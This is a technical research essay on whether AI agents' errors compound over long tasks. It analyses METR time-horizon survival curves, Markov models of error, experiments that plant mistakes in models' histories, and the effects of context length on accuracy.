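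Giving each run its own intercept in a regression has the same weakness. Miller and Sanjurjo note that individual intercepts remove the upward bias from pooling different players but strengthen the bias against finding streaks. They also used a permutation test, which rearranges each player's hits and misses to avoid both biases. For agents, such a test assumes that a run's length doesn't depend on the order of its errors. If a second error in a row usually ends the run, the rearranged runs aren't a fair comparison.

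### Wrong labels that create memory

Mislabeled steps can make a true Markov chain appear to have memory. One example is the earlier two-state chain with a labeler that gets 5% of steps wrong at random. In that chain, a run on track has a 0.05 chance of being in error at the next step, and a run in error has a 0.4 chance of recovering.

| Last two labels | Share of latest "error" labels that are wrong | Chance that the next label is "on track" |
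|---|---|---|
| On track, then error | 48% | 65% |
| Error, then error | 6% | 44% |

Recovery appears to become harder after the first step in error, as in a semi-Markov model, although the true chance of recovery is 40% at every step. Runs are on track eight times as often as they are in error, so even a small share of false alarms produces many isolated error labels. Most of these disappear at the next step, whereas an error label that follows another is nearly always correct. The earlier label is informative because the latest one is unreliable, not because the agent's past affects its chance of recovery.

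Repeated runs and task intercepts don't solve this problem. A team can have two people label the same sample of traces, estimate how often labels are wrong, and then fit a hidden Markov model, which treats the labels as noisy readings of a true state that follows a Markov chain. A labeler who reads a trace in order may also judge later steps more harshly after finding a mistake. This would directly make later labels depend on earlier ones, and a model that assumes random labeling errors would describe it poorly.

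Noise can also hide a real effect. Miller and Sanjurjo point out that one successful shot is only a weak sign that a player is "hot", so comparing shots after a hit with shots after a miss underestimates the effect of being hot. If an agent's errors come from, say, a misunderstanding that lasts for many steps, a single error is a similarly weak sign of that misunderstanding.

### A half-life for AI agents

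The best-known data on how agents fail at longer tasks come from METR, an organization that evaluates AI models. Its researchers measure or estimate how long each task takes a skilled person, have a model attempt the task several times, and plot the model's success rate against the person's time. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the fitted success rate is 50%.

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing for each minute the task would take a person. The success rate on a task of t minutes is then

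S(t) = 2^(−t/T)

where T, the 50% horizon, is the agent's half-life. Doubling a task's length squares the chance of success. The 80% horizon should be 0.32 times the 50% horizon, which for Claude 3.7 Sonnet means 19 minutes out of 59. METR's estimate was 15 minutes, reasonably close given the noise.

Ord inferred from this fit that long tasks probably consist of many subtasks, that failing any one fails the whole, and that agents were not very good at recovering from mistakes. He warned in a footnote that if some tasks have higher hazards per minute than others, the combined curve will have a declining hazard even if the hazard is constant within every task.

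In January 2026, Gus Hamilton fitted Weibull curves to the METR data. The estimated shape parameter was below 1, which implies a declining hazard, for every model (mostly around 0.6) and for humans (about 0.37). In February, Ord accepted in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* that the hazard probably declines rather than staying constant.

The Weibull curve has a close rival. METR uses a logistic curve in the logarithm of human time, also called a log-logistic curve:

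S(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here h is the 50% horizon and β sets the steepness. According to Ord, this curve fits slightly better than the Weibull, but the data aren't enough to tell which is right. The choice matters greatly for work that needs high reliability, because the Weibull's 99% horizon is only one twentieth as long as this curve's. In a March note on modeling choices, METR (2026) tested how well each curve predicted results on task families left out of the fit. A logistic curve with the same slope for all models did best, while the Weibull and most other logistic versions did about equally well. In a January note on the limits of time horizons, METR (2026) estimated that measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in each range of lengths, whereas the whole suite has about 230 tasks.

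The steepness of the curve also depends on a few odd failures. When METR changed every result for Claude Opus 4.6 on tasks under 15 minutes to a success, the model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The horizon fell despite the better results because the curve became steeper without the failures on easy tasks. In a survival model, a shallow curve implies a declining hazard, so a handful of unusually difficult short tasks can contribute to that finding.

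### Why the curve says little about what happens during a run

The values on such a curve at 10 minutes and at 2 hours come from different tasks, and a 2-hour task is not a 10-minute task that continued. The curve therefore doesn't show how any single run changes over time.

If a single error fails a task, the memory-free mixture has a declining hazard overall, even though the hazard is constant within each task. Its success rate over n steps is (0.98ⁿ + 0.80ⁿ)/2, and a Weibull curve through the values at 1 and 20 steps has a shape of 0.74, well within the range for AI models. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* reports a simulation in which a constant hazard within tasks produced a fitted shape of 0.53.

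Tasks of equal length differ greatly in how hard they are for AI. According to *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, Nguyen and Fithian found that 83% of METR's sets of repeated runs were all successes or all failures, compared with about 60% expected under independence. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a February 2026 analysis by Jonas Moss, gave each task its own difficulty. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 80% horizon was 21 minutes for a task of average difficulty for its length, but 0.8 minutes for a task chosen at random, because the hardest tasks lower the average success rate.

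Part of that spread comes from errors in the human times. When nobody completed a task under timed conditions, researchers guessed how long it would take, and METR estimates that about one in five of those guesses is off by more than a factor of four. A statistician who works with METR replied to Moss that the analysis counts such errors as differences in difficulty, and reported much longer 80% horizons from a model that separates the two. The exact size of the spread is therefore uncertain. However, the agreement between repeated runs doesn't depend on the human times, and it is hard to explain without large differences between tasks.

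The human value of 0.37 has a similar problem. Ord noted in 2025 that the human curve combines people of different ability, and that such a mixture declines more slowly than any one person's curve would. The low value is therefore only weak evidence that people are better than agents at recovering from mistakes.

Human time is also a poor measure of an agent's progress. METR stresses that a time horizon is not how long an AI can work on its own, since models that solve a task are usually much faster than people. If the number of steps an agent needs grows with human time to the power 0.7, a task that takes people ten times as long takes the agent about five times as many steps. A constant hazard per step would then give a Weibull shape of 0.7 in human time.

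A declining curve therefore isn't evidence that agents improve during a run, nor does it refute self-conditioning. METR's scores record whether the final result passed, not how many errors came before it. If the first error always makes the task fail, self-conditioning could make later errors more frequent without changing the success rate. If agents can repair errors, self-conditioning could make the hazard rise within each task while differences between tasks still make the combined curve decline.

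*Within-task hazards of AI agents* proves that if the hazard within each task follows a Weibull curve with shape k, and tasks differ by a constant factor in their hazards, then a log-logistic curve with steepness β is compatible with every k from β upward. With a β of 0.8, for example, the hazard within tasks could fall (k = 0.8), stay constant (k = 1) or rise steeply (k = 2), and the log-logistic curve would be identical, so more data of the same kind could not distinguish these cases.

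### What repeated runs add

Repeated runs of the same task can separate these cases, because a steeper rise within tasks requires larger differences between tasks to produce the same curve. Larger differences make runs of the same task agree more often. If a task with difficulty Z gives one run a success probability of exp(−Z(t/s)^k), where s is a scale, two independent runs both succeed with probability

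exp(−2Z(t/s)^k) = exp(−Z(2^(1/k) t/s)^k)

So two successes on a task of length t are as likely as one success on a task 2^(1/k) times as long, or twice as long if the hazard is constant. On tasks at the 50% horizon, again with a β of 0.8, two runs would both succeed 33% of the time if k is 0.8, 36% if k is 1 and 43% if k is 2.

*Within-task hazards of AI agents* applied this to METR's data and found no model whose 95% interval indicated a falling hazard within tasks. For the five leading models in METR's first data release, pairs of runs from different batches indicated a rising hazard. For example, GPT-5's estimated 1/k was 0.30, with an interval from 0.12 to 0.54, where 1 would mean a constant hazard. In the second release, the intervals indicated a rising hazard for nine of ten leading models when all tasks were included, but for none when the analysis used only tasks that people had completed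 under timed conditions.

The evidence for a rising hazard is suggestive at best. It assumes that runs are independent given the task, that the spread of difficulty is the same for short and long tasks, and that a task taking a person t minutes behaves like the first t minutes of a longer one. METR's data can't confirm the third assumption because no task appears at two lengths. Compounding errors would make k exceed 1, but so would tasks whose difficulty for AI grows faster than the time they take a person.

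An experiment can avoid that last problem by varying the length of the same kind of task. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) did this with nine models and 10,664 traces, and compared three curves for each of 36 combinations of model and task. Geometric decay, which implies a constant hazard, fitted best in 28. In the other eight, success held up until a critical length and then dropped, which implies a rising hazard. The third curve, a straight line, also implies a rising hazard, so the comparison could not have selected a falling one. The steepest decline was in a cipher task, where one misapplied edit makes every later step wrong. Its success curve therefore depends only on the chance of a first error, not on how many errors follow.

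## Do models make more errors after seeing their own?

Several research teams have planted mistakes in a model's history and compared its accuracy with and without them, so the difficulty of the task can't explain the difference. In most of these experiments, the mistakes lowered accuracy. Some of the experiments measure the chance of a new error by having the model take a new step after earlier wrong ones, while others measure the chance of recovery by having it try the same problem again.

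The idea predates today's agents. In *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, Zhang and colleagues (2023) found that models that began with a wrong answer often then supported it with false claims, many of which they could identify as false when asked separately. In *Large Language Models of Code Fail at Completing Code with Potential Bugs*, Dinh and colleagues (2023) found that a single potential bug in an unfinished program could cut a model's pass rate by more than half. Both studies used models that are now obsolete, and neither followed a run over many steps.

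### A running total with planted mistakes

The most direct evidence on new errors comes from a running-total task by Sinha and colleagues. The prompt lists 100 words, each with a number between −99 and 99. Each turn, the model receives one word, adds its number to the total, and replies with only the new total. The task requires no planning or outside knowledge.

Nearly all the models the researchers tested got the first turn right almost every time. But by turn 15, even Qwen3-32B, the best of the Qwen3 and Gemma3 models, had made at least one mistake in more than half of its runs. Models were close to perfect at looking up a number or adding two numbers when each skill was tested alone, so the difficulty lay in combining them while keeping a running total.

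Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the runs went on. A wrong total carried forward can't explain this, because the scoring counts only step errors. The two remaining explanations are that the context was getting longer and that it contained more of the model's own mistakes.

To separate the effect of earlier errors from that of a longer context, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones in the same format and chose what fraction of them were wrong. They then measured accuracy at turn 100. If none of the artificial answers are wrong, any fall in accuracy since turn 1 comes from the longer context. If accuracy falls further as the fraction of wrong answers rises, the errors cause that further fall.

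Both explanations were partly right. At turn 100, models were much more accurate with an error-free history than with one containing mistakes, but generally still less accurate than at turn 1. Accuracy kept falling as the planted error rate rose.

Larger models coped better with long histories but not with mistakes in them. Given an error-free history, three models with more than 200 billion parameters (Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B) were nearly perfect at turn 100. Their accuracy still dropped as the rate of errors planted in the history rose, so tests using only error-free histories would have missed the problem.

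This is good evidence of self-conditioning in models that answer without reasoning first. Its main weakness is that the planted mistakes were artificial, and a model might react differently to its own. The samples were also modest, with 100 runs for each Qwen3 and Gemma3 model and 20 to 50 for the largest models.

Gemma3 models that wrote out their reasoning in each reply still lost accuracy as the planted error rate rose. This version of the experiment is harder to interpret because the planted history also needs planted reasoning. Correct reasoning followed by a wrong total looks contradictory, and flawed reasoning can contain the error in either the lookup or the addition.

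Thinking models, which are trained with reinforcement learning to reason at length before they answer, gave a different result. With thinking switched on, the Qwen3 models were about as accurate at turn 100 when every earlier answer in the history was wrong as when every one was correct.

### The last turn or the whole history

For the Markov assumption, it matters which planted mistakes caused the later errors. If the planted error rate is 50%, turn 99 is wrong half the time, and about 49 of the 98 turns before it are wrong. A state that records only whether the latest turn was right captures the whole effect if turn 99 alone matters, but not if the older mistakes also matter.

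Planting errors at random can't separate these cases, as two hypothetical models show. In the last-turn model, the chance of an error is 5% if the latest turn was right and 55% if it was wrong, whatever happened earlier. In the whole-history model, the chance is 5% plus half the percentage of earlier turns that were wrong. Both models therefore have a 5% chance of an error after a perfect history and a 55% chance after a history of nothing but errors.

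| Answers shown at turns 1–99 | Error at turn 100: last-turn model | Error at turn 100: whole-history model |
|---|---|---|
| All right | 5% | 5% |
| Half wrong, at random | 30% | 30% |
| All wrong | 55% | 55% |
| Half of turns 1–98 wrong, turn 99 right | 5% | 30% |
| Turns 1–98 right, turn 99 wrong | 55% | 5.5% |

Sinha and colleagues used only the kinds of history in the first three rows, for which the two models give identical predictions. Average accuracy in ordinary runs would hardly help tell the models apart, because both give an error rate of about 10% by turn 100. Plotting the error rate against the planted rate could sometimes help, because the last-turn model requires a straight line. A clear bend would rule that model out, but a straight line would be consistent with both.

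The experiment therefore shows that accuracy depends on the history, but not that it depends on turns before the last one. A test of this would keep the last turn correct and vary the earlier ones, as in the fourth row. In the running-total task, one correct turn at the end isn't quite enough, because if turn 98 is wrong and turn 99 gives the true total, turn 99 is a correction instead of an ordinary addition. It would be better to keep the last five turns correct and plant mistakes only in turns 1 to 94, with the same words in the same order in every history.

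About 35 histories of each kind would usually be enough to tell an error rate of 5% from one of 30%. Telling 5% from 10% would take about 430 of each.

Varying the number of correct turns at the end would also show how long a mistake affects later turns. If the effect disappears after three correct turns, a state that covers the last three turns is enough. If the effect doesn't fade, the state needs to include something like a count of errors.

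### Deleting old turns and asking for checks

Older turns may indeed affect performance. Sinha and colleagues kept only the most recent turns in Gemma3 12B's context, and its performance improved significantly as they kept fewer. The model didn't need the deleted turns, because the next total depends only on the previous total and the new word.

Under the last-turn model, deleting older turns would not affect later errors. But a smaller window shortens the context as well as removing mistakes, so the trial doesn't show that the older mistakes caused later ones. Replacing the deleted turns with neutral text of the same length would separate the effect of the mistakes from the effect of length.

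Asking models to check their previous total before continuing worked less well. Gemma3 models that reasoned in their replies did better at first, but the checks used up the context window, and accuracy then collapsed more sharply. The Qwen3 thinking models barely improved and sometimes made arithmetic mistakes during the check.

### Failed agent runs read by hand

Sinha and colleagues also looked for self-conditioning in more realistic tasks. They read failed agent runs in which other researchers had annotated the mistakes, and picked out those where the agent seemed to repeat earlier mistakes until it failed. They estimated that this happened in roughly 20% of failures on GAIA (questions that require web browsing and other tools), 48% on ALFWorld (household tasks in a text simulation) and 33% on WebShop (shopping on a simulated website). In one WebShop run, the agent kept rewording its search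 and paging through irrelevant results.

These percentages are weak evidence of a causal effect, mainly because the collection contains no successful runs. If agents repeated mistakes in 48% of successful ALFWorld runs too, repetition would be unrelated to failure. Even a large difference between failed and successful runs wouldn't show that seeing a mistake led the agent to repeat it. An agent that can't find an object may keep looking in the wrong places whether or not its context lists the earlier searches.

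Some of these runs may also be loops that a semi-Markov model can represent. Sinha and colleagues say they rely on the artificial task partly because judging whether a step is correct is subjective in these tasks.

### Another attempt at the same problem

An agent in the error state often has its failed attempt in its context when it tries again. *Contextual Drag* (Cheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested how this affects 11 reasoning models on eight tasks covering mathematics, science, general knowledge, code and the Game of 24, a puzzle about combining four numbers to make 24. Each model received a problem either on its own or with one or two wrong draft solutions. The researchers told the model to check each draft, give a verdict and then solve the problem.

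| Model and task | No draft | One wrong draft | Two wrong drafts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, HMMT 2025 (competition mathematics) | 91.1% | 84.8% | 85.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, HMMT 2025 | 99.4% | 99.4% | 98.2% |
| Nemotron-32B, HMMT 2025 | 80.4% | 65.5% | 64.6% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, HMMT 2025 | 58.6% | 20.5% | 24.7% |
| Qwen3-32B, GPQA (science) | 57.6% | 34.2% | 23.3% |
| Qwen3-32B, Game of 24 | 78.5% | 43.4% | 25.5% |
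| GPT-OSS-120B, Game of 24 | 77.3% | 56.9% | 57.1% |

The open-weight models typically dropped 10 to 20 percentage points in competition mathematics, and many drops were larger on the other tasks. GPT-5 and the two Gemini models lost at most about 6 points with one wrong draft. Cheng and colleagues tested these three only on competition mathematics, with 10 to 21 problems in each set, so the smaller losses may not carry over to other tasks. The researchers also chose problems that strong open-weight models sometimes but not always solved. The drops would probably be smaller over a full benchmark, which includes many easier problems.

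They then labeled the draft as wrong for six of the models. Accuracy was still below the no-draft level in 42 of 48 combinations of model and task, but the label helped some models much more than others. On GPQA, Nemotron-32B scored 66.8% without a draft, 49.4% with an unlabeled wrong draft and 64.9% with a labeled one. GPT-OSS-120B did worse with the label on one set of ten competition problems, scoring 66% without a draft, 44% with an unlabeled wrong draft and 25% with a labeled one.

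Five of the six exceptions came from a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, where labeling the draft as wrong also rules out one of the options. Nemotron-32B did almost as well with the labeled draft as with no draft at all. The labeled prompt still contains the whole draft, so this suggests that the extra length of prompts with drafts explains little of the drop.

Many of the drafts came from other models, so the experiment tests the effect of seeing wrong attempts in general more than the effect of a model seeing its own. But GPT-OSS-20B got steadily worse when it repeatedly revised its own solutions. Taking the most common answer from independent attempts improved its accuracy.

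In *Pigeonholing*, Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues (2026) repeated a question and the same wrong answer from the model up to five times in the context before the user asked the question again. Across six multiple-choice benchmarks, the accuracy of three small open-weight models fell by 10–42% after one wrong answer and by 24–62% after five.

This comes closer to a test of Markov order. The latest turn is wrong in every condition, while the number of wrong turns before it varies. A state that records only whether the latest answer was wrong can't explain a further fall in accuracy. But the context also gets longer, and length alone can lower accuracy even if the extra text is only whitespace, according to research cited in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026). A fair control would put four neutral turns before a single wrong one.

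Cheng and colleagues' two-draft condition supports the same conclusion and has the same weakness. Open-weight models did worse with two wrong drafts than with one wrong draft in 29 of 32 combinations of model and task outside competition mathematics.

Each failed attempt is another step in the error state, so these results suggest that recovery becomes less likely the longer an error lasts. The same problems appear after one wrong turn and after five, so problem difficulty can't explain the decline, though it could in recorded traces. A semi-Markov model could represent this part of the effect.

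Nam and colleagues found large drops in proprietary models too. Five turns with wrong answers lowered the coding accuracy of GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro by 36% on average, on problems each model had failed at its first attempt. On 43 questions about shapes, the average drop was 37%. The user in these conversations never objected to the wrong answers, whereas an agent often gets an error message or sees that a page hasn't changed. The drops could be smaller for agents that receive such clear feedback.

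### Why thinking helps in one task but not the other

With thinking on, wrong totals did not affect the Qwen3 models. But Qwen3-32B, also with thinking on, scored 35 points lower on the Game of 24 after a single wrong draft. Both experiments used the same family of models, so the difference probably comes from the tasks.

In the running-total task, a thinking model has little need for its earlier answers. Each turn asks for a new addition, and the user's messages contain every word so far, so the model can recompute the total from the beginning. Sinha and colleagues read the models' reasoning and found no references to earlier answers. In Cheng and colleagues' experiment, a draft is a worked solution to the same problem the model has to solve, so it is much harder to ignore.

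The instruction to check the draft doesn't seem to be the main cause of the lower scores. When Cheng and colleagues removed it, GPT-OSS-120B improved from 48.5% to 53.0% on HMMT 2025, still below the 61.0% it scored without a draft. Nemotron-32B fell from 49.4% to 39.4% on GPQA.

The effect of an error may also depend on how difficult the problem is. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) took problems that a model had originally solved, changed one step of its written reasoning to a wrong one, deleted everything after it, and made the model continue. Gemma 2 9B then ended with a wrong answer 3.9% of the time on grade-school mathematics and 40.9% of the time on a collection of harder reasoning tasks. On multi-step arithmetic from the harder collection, changing numbers or operations led to a wrong answer 64.5% of the time.

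A model may therefore be able to ignore a mistake when it could easily do the work without the surrounding text. That would fit the contrast between simple sums and competition mathematics. Ease can't be the whole explanation, though, because the first addition was also easy for models without thinking, and they still became less accurate after planted mistakes.

Models may also reason less thoroughly when their context contains extra material. *Reasoning Shift* (2026) reports that additional context shortened models' reasoning and reduced the number of self-checks. Adding "Wait, let's check everything again" to the end of the reasoning recovered some of the lost accuracy, but this worked better when the researchers also removed the additional context.

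Whether thinking models recover from mistakes more often than ordinary models also depends on the task. In *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026), thinking models recovered from detected failures in their reasoning two to three times as often as ordinary models on tasks that reward step-by-step computation, but ordinary models recovered more often on LogiQA2, which the paper treats as a pattern-matching task.

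An agent's run includes both situations. After repairing an error, the agent moves on to new steps, and thinking may keep the old mistakes from affecting them. Until it repairs the error, it is working on something it has just got wrong, and the experiments with failed drafts are more relevant.

### Imitation of the context

The leading explanation for self-conditioning is imitation. Language models learn to predict what text comes next, so a history full of mistakes may make another mistake the most likely continuation. The same tendency lets a model learn a task from a few examples in its prompt. Sinha and colleagues suggest that larger models are still susceptible because they are better at continuing whatever pattern the context contains.

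There is plenty of evidence that models copy earlier mistakes. Nam and colleagues planted wrong answers to GPQA questions and counted how often a model's own wrong answer matched the planted one. After ten wrong turns, between 75% and 99% of wrong answers matched in seven open-weight models, compared with 33% for a random choice among the three wrong options. The researchers picked the planted answers at random, so many were mistakes the model would have been unlikely to make. The high match rates therefore weaken the objection that artificial mistakes might not affect a model.

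Models can also copy the structure of a solution. In the Game of 24, Cheng and colleagues represented each solution as a tree of arithmetic operations and counted the changes needed to turn one tree into another. Solutions written after a wrong draft were closer to that draft than solutions written without one. The Gemma3 models in the running-total task copied the format of their history. When the history contained only answers, they stopped writing out their reasoning, although the prompt included an instruction to reason.

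Copying explains repeated answers better than it explains new errors. In the running-total task, the right answer changes almost every turn, so the model is unlikely to go wrong by reproducing an old total. Its history would have to affect it in a more general way, and Sinha and colleagues suggest a drift toward "a personality that makes errors". Researchers could test this by planting a consistent mistake, such as totals that are always 10 too high. New mistakes that were also 10 too high would point to imitation of a rule, while more frequent but scattered mistakes would fit a general loss of accuracy.

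In *Written Once, Read Differently*, Armstrong (2026) examined how an earlier answer influences a later one inside 22 open-weight models. Armstrong set the model's first answer to Yes or No, for example on whether chess is a sport, and then asked a different question about chess. Changing that one token shifted the second answer. Removing a single direction from the models' activations eliminated at least 83% of the shift in every model.

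For some pairs of questions, the first answer pushed the second away from agreement, and in one model, a different system prompt reversed the sign of the circuit that reads the direction. Armstrong measured shifts between answers instead of error rates, and switched thinking off in the Qwen3 models. The work therefore supports the claim that a model's own answers affect later ones, but it doesn't establish that this mechanism produces more mistakes.

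### Reinforcement learning and deleted reasoning

Reinforcement learning might protect models because it rewards them for reaching the right answer rather than for producing the most likely continuation. The Qwen3 thinking result fits this explanation, but the thinking models Sinha and colleagues tested also reasoned at length before answering, so the training may not explain the result. Reasoning models also lost accuracy in Cheng and colleagues' experiments, so this training isn't enough to protect a model in every setting.

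The contents of the training data may matter more. Nam and colleagues trained three small models once with ordinary reinforcement learning and once with wrong answers planted in the training prompts. They then tested the models with three incorrect turns already in the context. Qwen2.5-3B averaged 43% on social-reasoning tests before training, 46% after ordinary training and 63% after training with planted errors. The benefit was uneven, and Qwen3-4B gained nothing on logical reasoning. Training with planted errors also didn't reliably help models correct their own answers over several attempts.

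Supervised training on corrected mistakes has had mixed results. In *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025) put artificial errors into reasoning and trained models to recognize and correct them. The models did not improve significantly, even on simple tasks, and often repeated a mistake after catching it. Wu and colleagues attribute much of the problem to differences between artificial errors and those models make themselves. Reinforcement learning on a model's own attempts avoids that mismatch.

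Cheng and colleagues had more success with a narrower aim, training GPT-OSS-20B to start from scratch once it judged a draft wrong. With a wrong draft in the context, its accuracy rose from 17.5% to 40.6% on AIME 2024, but only from 18.8% to 20.7% on AIME 2025. The model also became worse at using correct drafts. An agent trained this way could discard useful work along with the mistakes.

Jia and Mu offer indirect evidence that reinforcement learning makes models less likely to be misled by earlier errors. Planted errors led to wrong answers less often in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B than in the other models they tested, and they credit its training. But that model learned from the outputs of a larger model that had gone through reinforcement learning, so its resistance to planted errors could come from imitating careful reasoning.

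Another possible cause is that software often deletes a thinking model's reasoning after each turn and keeps only the answer, which could stop a flawed argument from influencing later turns. In the running-total experiments, planted mistakes lowered the accuracy of models whose old reasoning stayed in the context, but not of models whose reasoning was deleted. However, these were different models with different training, which could also explain the result.

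Cheng and colleagues also removed the thinking from their drafts, and accuracy still fell, so removing the thinking isn't enough to prevent the effect when a wrong solution remains. A direct test would be to run the Qwen3 thinking models on the running-total task with their old reasoning left in. If the models then became less accurate as the planted error rate rose, deleting that reasoning would be part of the explanation.

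### Newer models in conversations

Experiments with conversations include more recent models, but they usually change all of a model's earlier replies, both right and wrong. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (Huang, Choshen and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.2 and three open reasoning models. Accuracy fell when a user revealed a mathematics problem piece by piece instead of all at once, and omitting the model's earlier replies recovered part of that loss.

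Huang and colleagues also had another AI model look for unwanted carry-over in 729 responses by GPT-5.2 to real conversations. It flagged 14% of them, for example because code for one method contained settings that belonged to another. The three most common types accounted for 96 flagged cases, and the carry-over disappeared in all of them when the researchers replaced the earlier replies with unrelated text of the same length and generated the responses again.

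Extra length alone therefore seems unlikely to have caused these problems, but the result is less decisive than it looks. Removing the earlier replies left the model with nothing to carry over. Some flags would probably have disappeared even if GPT-5.2 had answered again with the original history, because its responses vary.

*What if LLMs Ate Their Words* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested five models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Grok 4.5, on conversations in which a user revealed a task gradually. The researchers replaced all of the model's earlier replies with "Acknowledged" and had it write its final answer again. The average score rose from 0.550 to 0.577 on a scale from 0 to 1. In a subset of 264 conversations, replacements as long as the original replies gave almost the same gain as short ones (0.068 and 0.069), so the gain didn't come from a shorter context.

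Removing earlier replies helped GPT-5.6 Luna and Grok 4.5 on average, but it lowered DeepSeek V3.2's score by 0.149. It also lowered scores on coding tasks by 0.133 across the models. Earlier replies contain useful work as well as mistakes, so the average gain is a poor estimate of the harm the mistakes do.

Li and colleagues then replaced one reply at a time in 237 conversations that had gone badly. In 64% of them, at least one replacement improved the score. The size of the effect had almost no correlation (−0.005) with the reply's distance from the end of the conversation.

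The model rewrote all the later replies after each replacement, so an early change could have reached the final answer through the turns in between, as it could in a Markov chain. The effect on the final answer therefore doesn't show that memory reaches far beyond the last turn. Chance variation also played a part. Of 60 replacements with large effects that the researchers repeated twice, 17 did not give the same kind of result every time. Changing only an early reply while keeping the later ones fixed would test whether that reply affects the final answer directly.

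## Error rates as the context grows

An agent's error rate can rise during a run even if the agent has made no earlier mistakes, because the model has more text to read with each step. The context-length effect is any change in error rate that a longer context causes, even if that context contains no errors.

If the error rate changes as the context grows, the process is not time-homogeneous, but it can still satisfy the Markov assumption. If every run's context grew by the same amount at each step, two on-track runs at the same step would have the same risk of error, whatever happened earlier.

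In real runs, though, the context grows at different speeds. By step 20, an agent that has opened several long web pages may have 40,000 tokens in its context while another has 10,000. Both are on track, but their earlier actions have given them different risks of error, so the label "on track" is no longer enough to predict the next error. Adding context length to the state would fix this, and software can easily record that length at every step.

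### Length, steps and errors rise together

In ordinary traces, it is hard to tell whether the error rate rises because the context is longer or because there are more earlier errors. Every step adds text, and the number of earlier errors can only go up. Errors also lengthen the context, because failed commands return error messages and repairs take extra steps.

Tasks may also get harder as the context grows. In *LOCA-bench*, Zeng, Huang and He (2026) gave agents 15 kinds of office task and varied the amount of data in the environment from 8,000 to 256,000 tokens, keeping the instructions the same. Claude Opus 4.5's success rate fell from 96.0% to 14.7%, and GPT-5.2's from 72.0% to 21.3%. But one task was to list every final exam a student had to take, so more data could mean more exams to find and more chances to miss one. The number of tool calls also stopped rising once the data passed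 96,000 tokens, although there was more to read. The fall in success rates therefore combines the effects of longer contexts, more work and a less thorough search.

*ProgramDistill* (2026) looked for an effect of context length in traces from coding agents. Deeper tasks required more repairs that depended on one another. Context length grew mostly up to depth 4, but success kept falling beyond it. Deeper tasks were also harder among runs with similar context lengths. Within each task, runs with longer prompts did slightly better (correlation 0.11). These results suggest that difficulty caused much of the decline, but they don't rule out harm from length. An agent that reads more of the code will have a longer context and may also find better repairs, which could hide any harm from length.

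### Adding text without adding work

Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, lengthened the context without changing the problem. They split short problems into the evidence needed to solve them and the question, then put up to 30,000 tokens of unrelated essays in between. The problems covered grade-school mathematics, general knowledge, coding and simple sums. In a separate trial, they asked the models to recite the evidence and question word for word.

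Llama 3.1 8B recited 970 of 1,000 general-knowledge problems perfectly at 30,000 tokens, but its accuracy at solving them was 24.2% lower than without the essays. The model could evidently find the evidence when asked to, but reciting and solving were separate trials, so this doesn't prove that it used the right evidence when solving.

Du and colleagues then replaced the essays with whitespace, which is less distracting, and accuracy still fell. When the whitespace came before the evidence, so that the evidence was next to the question, accuracy fell by up to 20% for Llama and 17% for Mistral 7B. They also masked the filler so that the model could attend only to the evidence and the question, while keeping the positions of the two far apart. With 30,000 masked tokens, Llama's accuracy fell by 50 percentage points on the sums and 20 on the mathematics, and Mistral's fell by 34 and 15.

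Closed models mostly lost less accuracy. GPT-4o made no errors on the sums at any length. On the mathematics with 30,000 whitespace tokens, it lost 7 points, while Gemini 2.0 gained 6. Claude was the exception, falling from 82.2% to 14.6% on the multiple-choice general-knowledge questions. Guessing would give 25%, so many of its failures were probably missing or unusable answers.

Liu (2026) argues in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* that masking is a poor way to isolate the effect of length. Liu hid a sentence such as "The secret code of the river is 4821" in filler and asked for the code. Qwen2.5-1.5B was right 96–99% of the time with 32,000 tokens of visible neutral filler, but only about half the time when the same filler was masked. Masking leaves long gaps between positions, which models never encounter in training, so the gaps themselves may cause the errors.

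Whitespace can also lower accuracy for reasons other than length. On general-knowledge questions, the same model scored 59.1% without filler, 57.5% with about 4,000 tokens of neutral text, and 36.0% with the same amount of whitespace. Liu's objection doesn't apply to the essays, because they were ordinary visible text, and Liu accepts that length may still harm reasoning. Du and colleagues' results are therefore fair evidence of a context-length effect in small models, but the masked and whitespace versions probably exaggerate it.

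### Competing statements

The content of the extra text can matter far more than its length. When Liu filled the context with statements in the same form as the evidence, Qwen2.5-1.5B's accuracy fell to between 11% and 21% at 8,000 to 32,000 tokens. Nearly all the harm came from statements that gave a different code for the river in the evidence. In contexts of 2,048 tokens, one such statement cut the probability of the right code to about a quarter of its short-context value (as a geometric mean), and six or more cut it to about 3%.

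Agents often produce rivals of this kind. After five edits to a file, the context may contain five versions of the same function, only one of them current. The old versions needn't contain errors to act as rivals, but an agent's own mistakes can also do so, which is one way self-conditioning could work. A rise in errors with context length may therefore come from outdated statements, in which case removing them would help more than shortening the context in general. Liu's evidence comes from models with at most 3 billion parameters on a single retrieval task, so the effect could be much larger or smaller in a modern agent.

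### Newer models

Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs*, tested nine models, including DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi-K2.6, on grade-school mathematics problems placed in 8,000, 32,000 or 64,000 tokens of other text. When the problem came at the end and the other text was problems with worked solutions, accuracy was between 86% and 100% at every length. Position mattered more than length, and the four newest models lost between 16 and 56 points when the problem was in the middle of a series of unanswered questions. An agent's latest tool result is usually at the end of the context, where these models did well, but the agent may also need a requirement or a file it read much earlier.

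These tests would miss a small effect of context length that still matters over a long run. Each condition had only 50 problems, too few to distinguish an error rate of 1% from one of 3%. For an agent, an increase from 1% to 3% per step would cut the chance of 100 error-free steps from 37% to 5%.

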